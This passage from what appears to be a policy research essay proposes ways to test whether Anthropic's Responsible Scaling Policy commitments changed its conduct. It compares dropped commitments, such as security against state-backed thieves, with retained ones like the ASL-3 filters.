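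Researchers could look for dropped commitments by tracking those listed in Zhu's collection of framework versions. Zhu found that developers had altered the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label, so researchers need to save their own copies.

RSP version 3.0 is a natural first case because Anthropic dropped some commitments in February 2026 and kept others. Researchers could track spending on a dropped goal, protection against state-backed thieves, which the old policy would probably have required soon. They could compare it with progress on the ASL-3 filters, which Anthropic remained committed to. If the spending falls behind Anthropic's 2025 plans while the filters keep improving, the old promise was probably having an effect.

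Anthropic's conduct since it dropped its promise to pause, such as withholding Mythos Preview, is weak evidence that it didn't need the promise to show restraint. But it adopted the Roadmap the same day, so this test compares two versions of the RSP rather than having an RSP with having none. The summer's security incidents also gave it new reasons for caution.

The first full comparison should wait until at least February 2027. It should give more weight to protections that Anthropic had not yet built than to those it already had, since a company may keep an old filter running because removing it would be awkward, even if it would never have built the filter without the commitment.
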